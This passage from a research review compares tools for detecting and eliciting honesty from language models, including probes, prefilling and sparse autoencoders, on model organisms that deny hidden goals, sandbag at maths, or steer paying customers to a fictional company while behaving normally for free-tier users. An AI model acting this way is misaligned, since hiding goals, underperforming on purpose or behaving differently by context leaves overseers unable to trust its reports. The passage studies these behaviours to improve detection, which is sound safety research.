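A few studies allow some comparison of tools on implanted and unimplanted behaviours. Wang and colleagues tested two settings with unmodified Claude and three with model organisms. The best method brought honesty to around 80% or more in both Claude settings and on the organism with a secret side constraint, although the training may have erased that organism's constraints. On the password-locked organism, the best method recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance. On the reward-model organism, honesty training reached 36% and prompting 10%. Because the rates don't consistently differ between implanted and unimplanted behaviours, a behaviour's origin may matter less than what the model is being dishonest about.

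The ranking of one method, adding random noise to the activations, depended heavily on the test case. It worked extremely well on the password-locked model but generally failed to raise honesty elsewhere. Researchers who had tested only password-locked models would have recommended it.

A looser comparison comes from two studies that share several researchers. The secret-keeping organisms in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* deny knowing something that affects their answers, and the censored Qwen models do something similar. Here is how three tools fared:

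| Tool | Secret-keeping organisms | Censored Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling the assistant's reply | Among the best | Among the best |
| User-turn sampling | Among the best | Made answers less honest than ordinary chat |
| Sparse autoencoders | Helped, but less than prefilling | No clear benefit |

So the ranking only partly held. The changes can't yet be attributed to implantation, because the studies used different base models and tasks. User-turn sampling failed on the smaller Qwen because the model tended to end the user's message almost at once. The larger one usually finished the message and then wrote a censored reply. A model organism built on the same models might well have done the same. Casademunt and colleagues also kept their autoencoder from using labels related to China, so that it couldn't serve as a simple search tool.

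*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a direct comparison. The researchers trained four kinds of probe on a large set of transcripts in which the text itself reveals any falsehood, then applied them to censored models and to eight model organisms that deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probes did worse on the organisms, the opposite of what we would expect if implantation made lies easy to detect. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 98% on every censored model except the smallest. On the organisms, the most flexible probe ranged from 63% to 99.7%, with a median of 90.8%.

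That is evidence against assuming that organisms are always the easier test, but the comparison is imperfect. The researchers kept only the censored models' answers that a judge scored as almost certainly deceptive or almost certainly truthful, which removes the hard cases. The lies also differ in content, since one group concerns political history and the other concerns the model's own goals. The study also provides little evidence about rankings, because scores that are all close to 100% are hard to rank, and on the organisms a simple self-report measure did as well as the probe, with a median of 91.3%. This measure compares the probabilities the model assigns to an admission and a denial.

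The probe's 63% AUROC came from an organism trained to do badly at maths and deny it. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was right, because the model doesn't necessarily believe it has that goal when nothing in the conversation brings it up. When they included an example of the behaviour, the AUROC rose to 93%. Their explanation is plausible, but it uses the probe's result to question the label that was supposed to test the probe. They supported the explanation with activation oracles, which are another measure.

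Their eighth organism shows that a probe's detection rate can depend heavily on context. The model steers business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs when they ask about renting computer chips, but behaves like the original model with customers on the free tier. With a threshold that allowed 2% false alarms, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers. When the system prompt described a free-tier user, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials, although the weights were identical. The researchers knew which customers to ask about because they had written the training data. An auditor looking for an objective that nobody implanted would first have to find the right context.

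Showing a model a quoted transcript and asking whether it contains falsehoods generally works better than asking the model about its own last answer. This ranking has held up best across studies. Wang and colleagues found it in their mixture of settings, Casademunt and colleagues on censored models, and Hopkins and colleagues on pressured lies. But the transcript method may be of limited use for finding hidden goals, because two models can give the same denial of the same goal, one truthfully and one not, and a judge who has only the transcript can't tell them apart.
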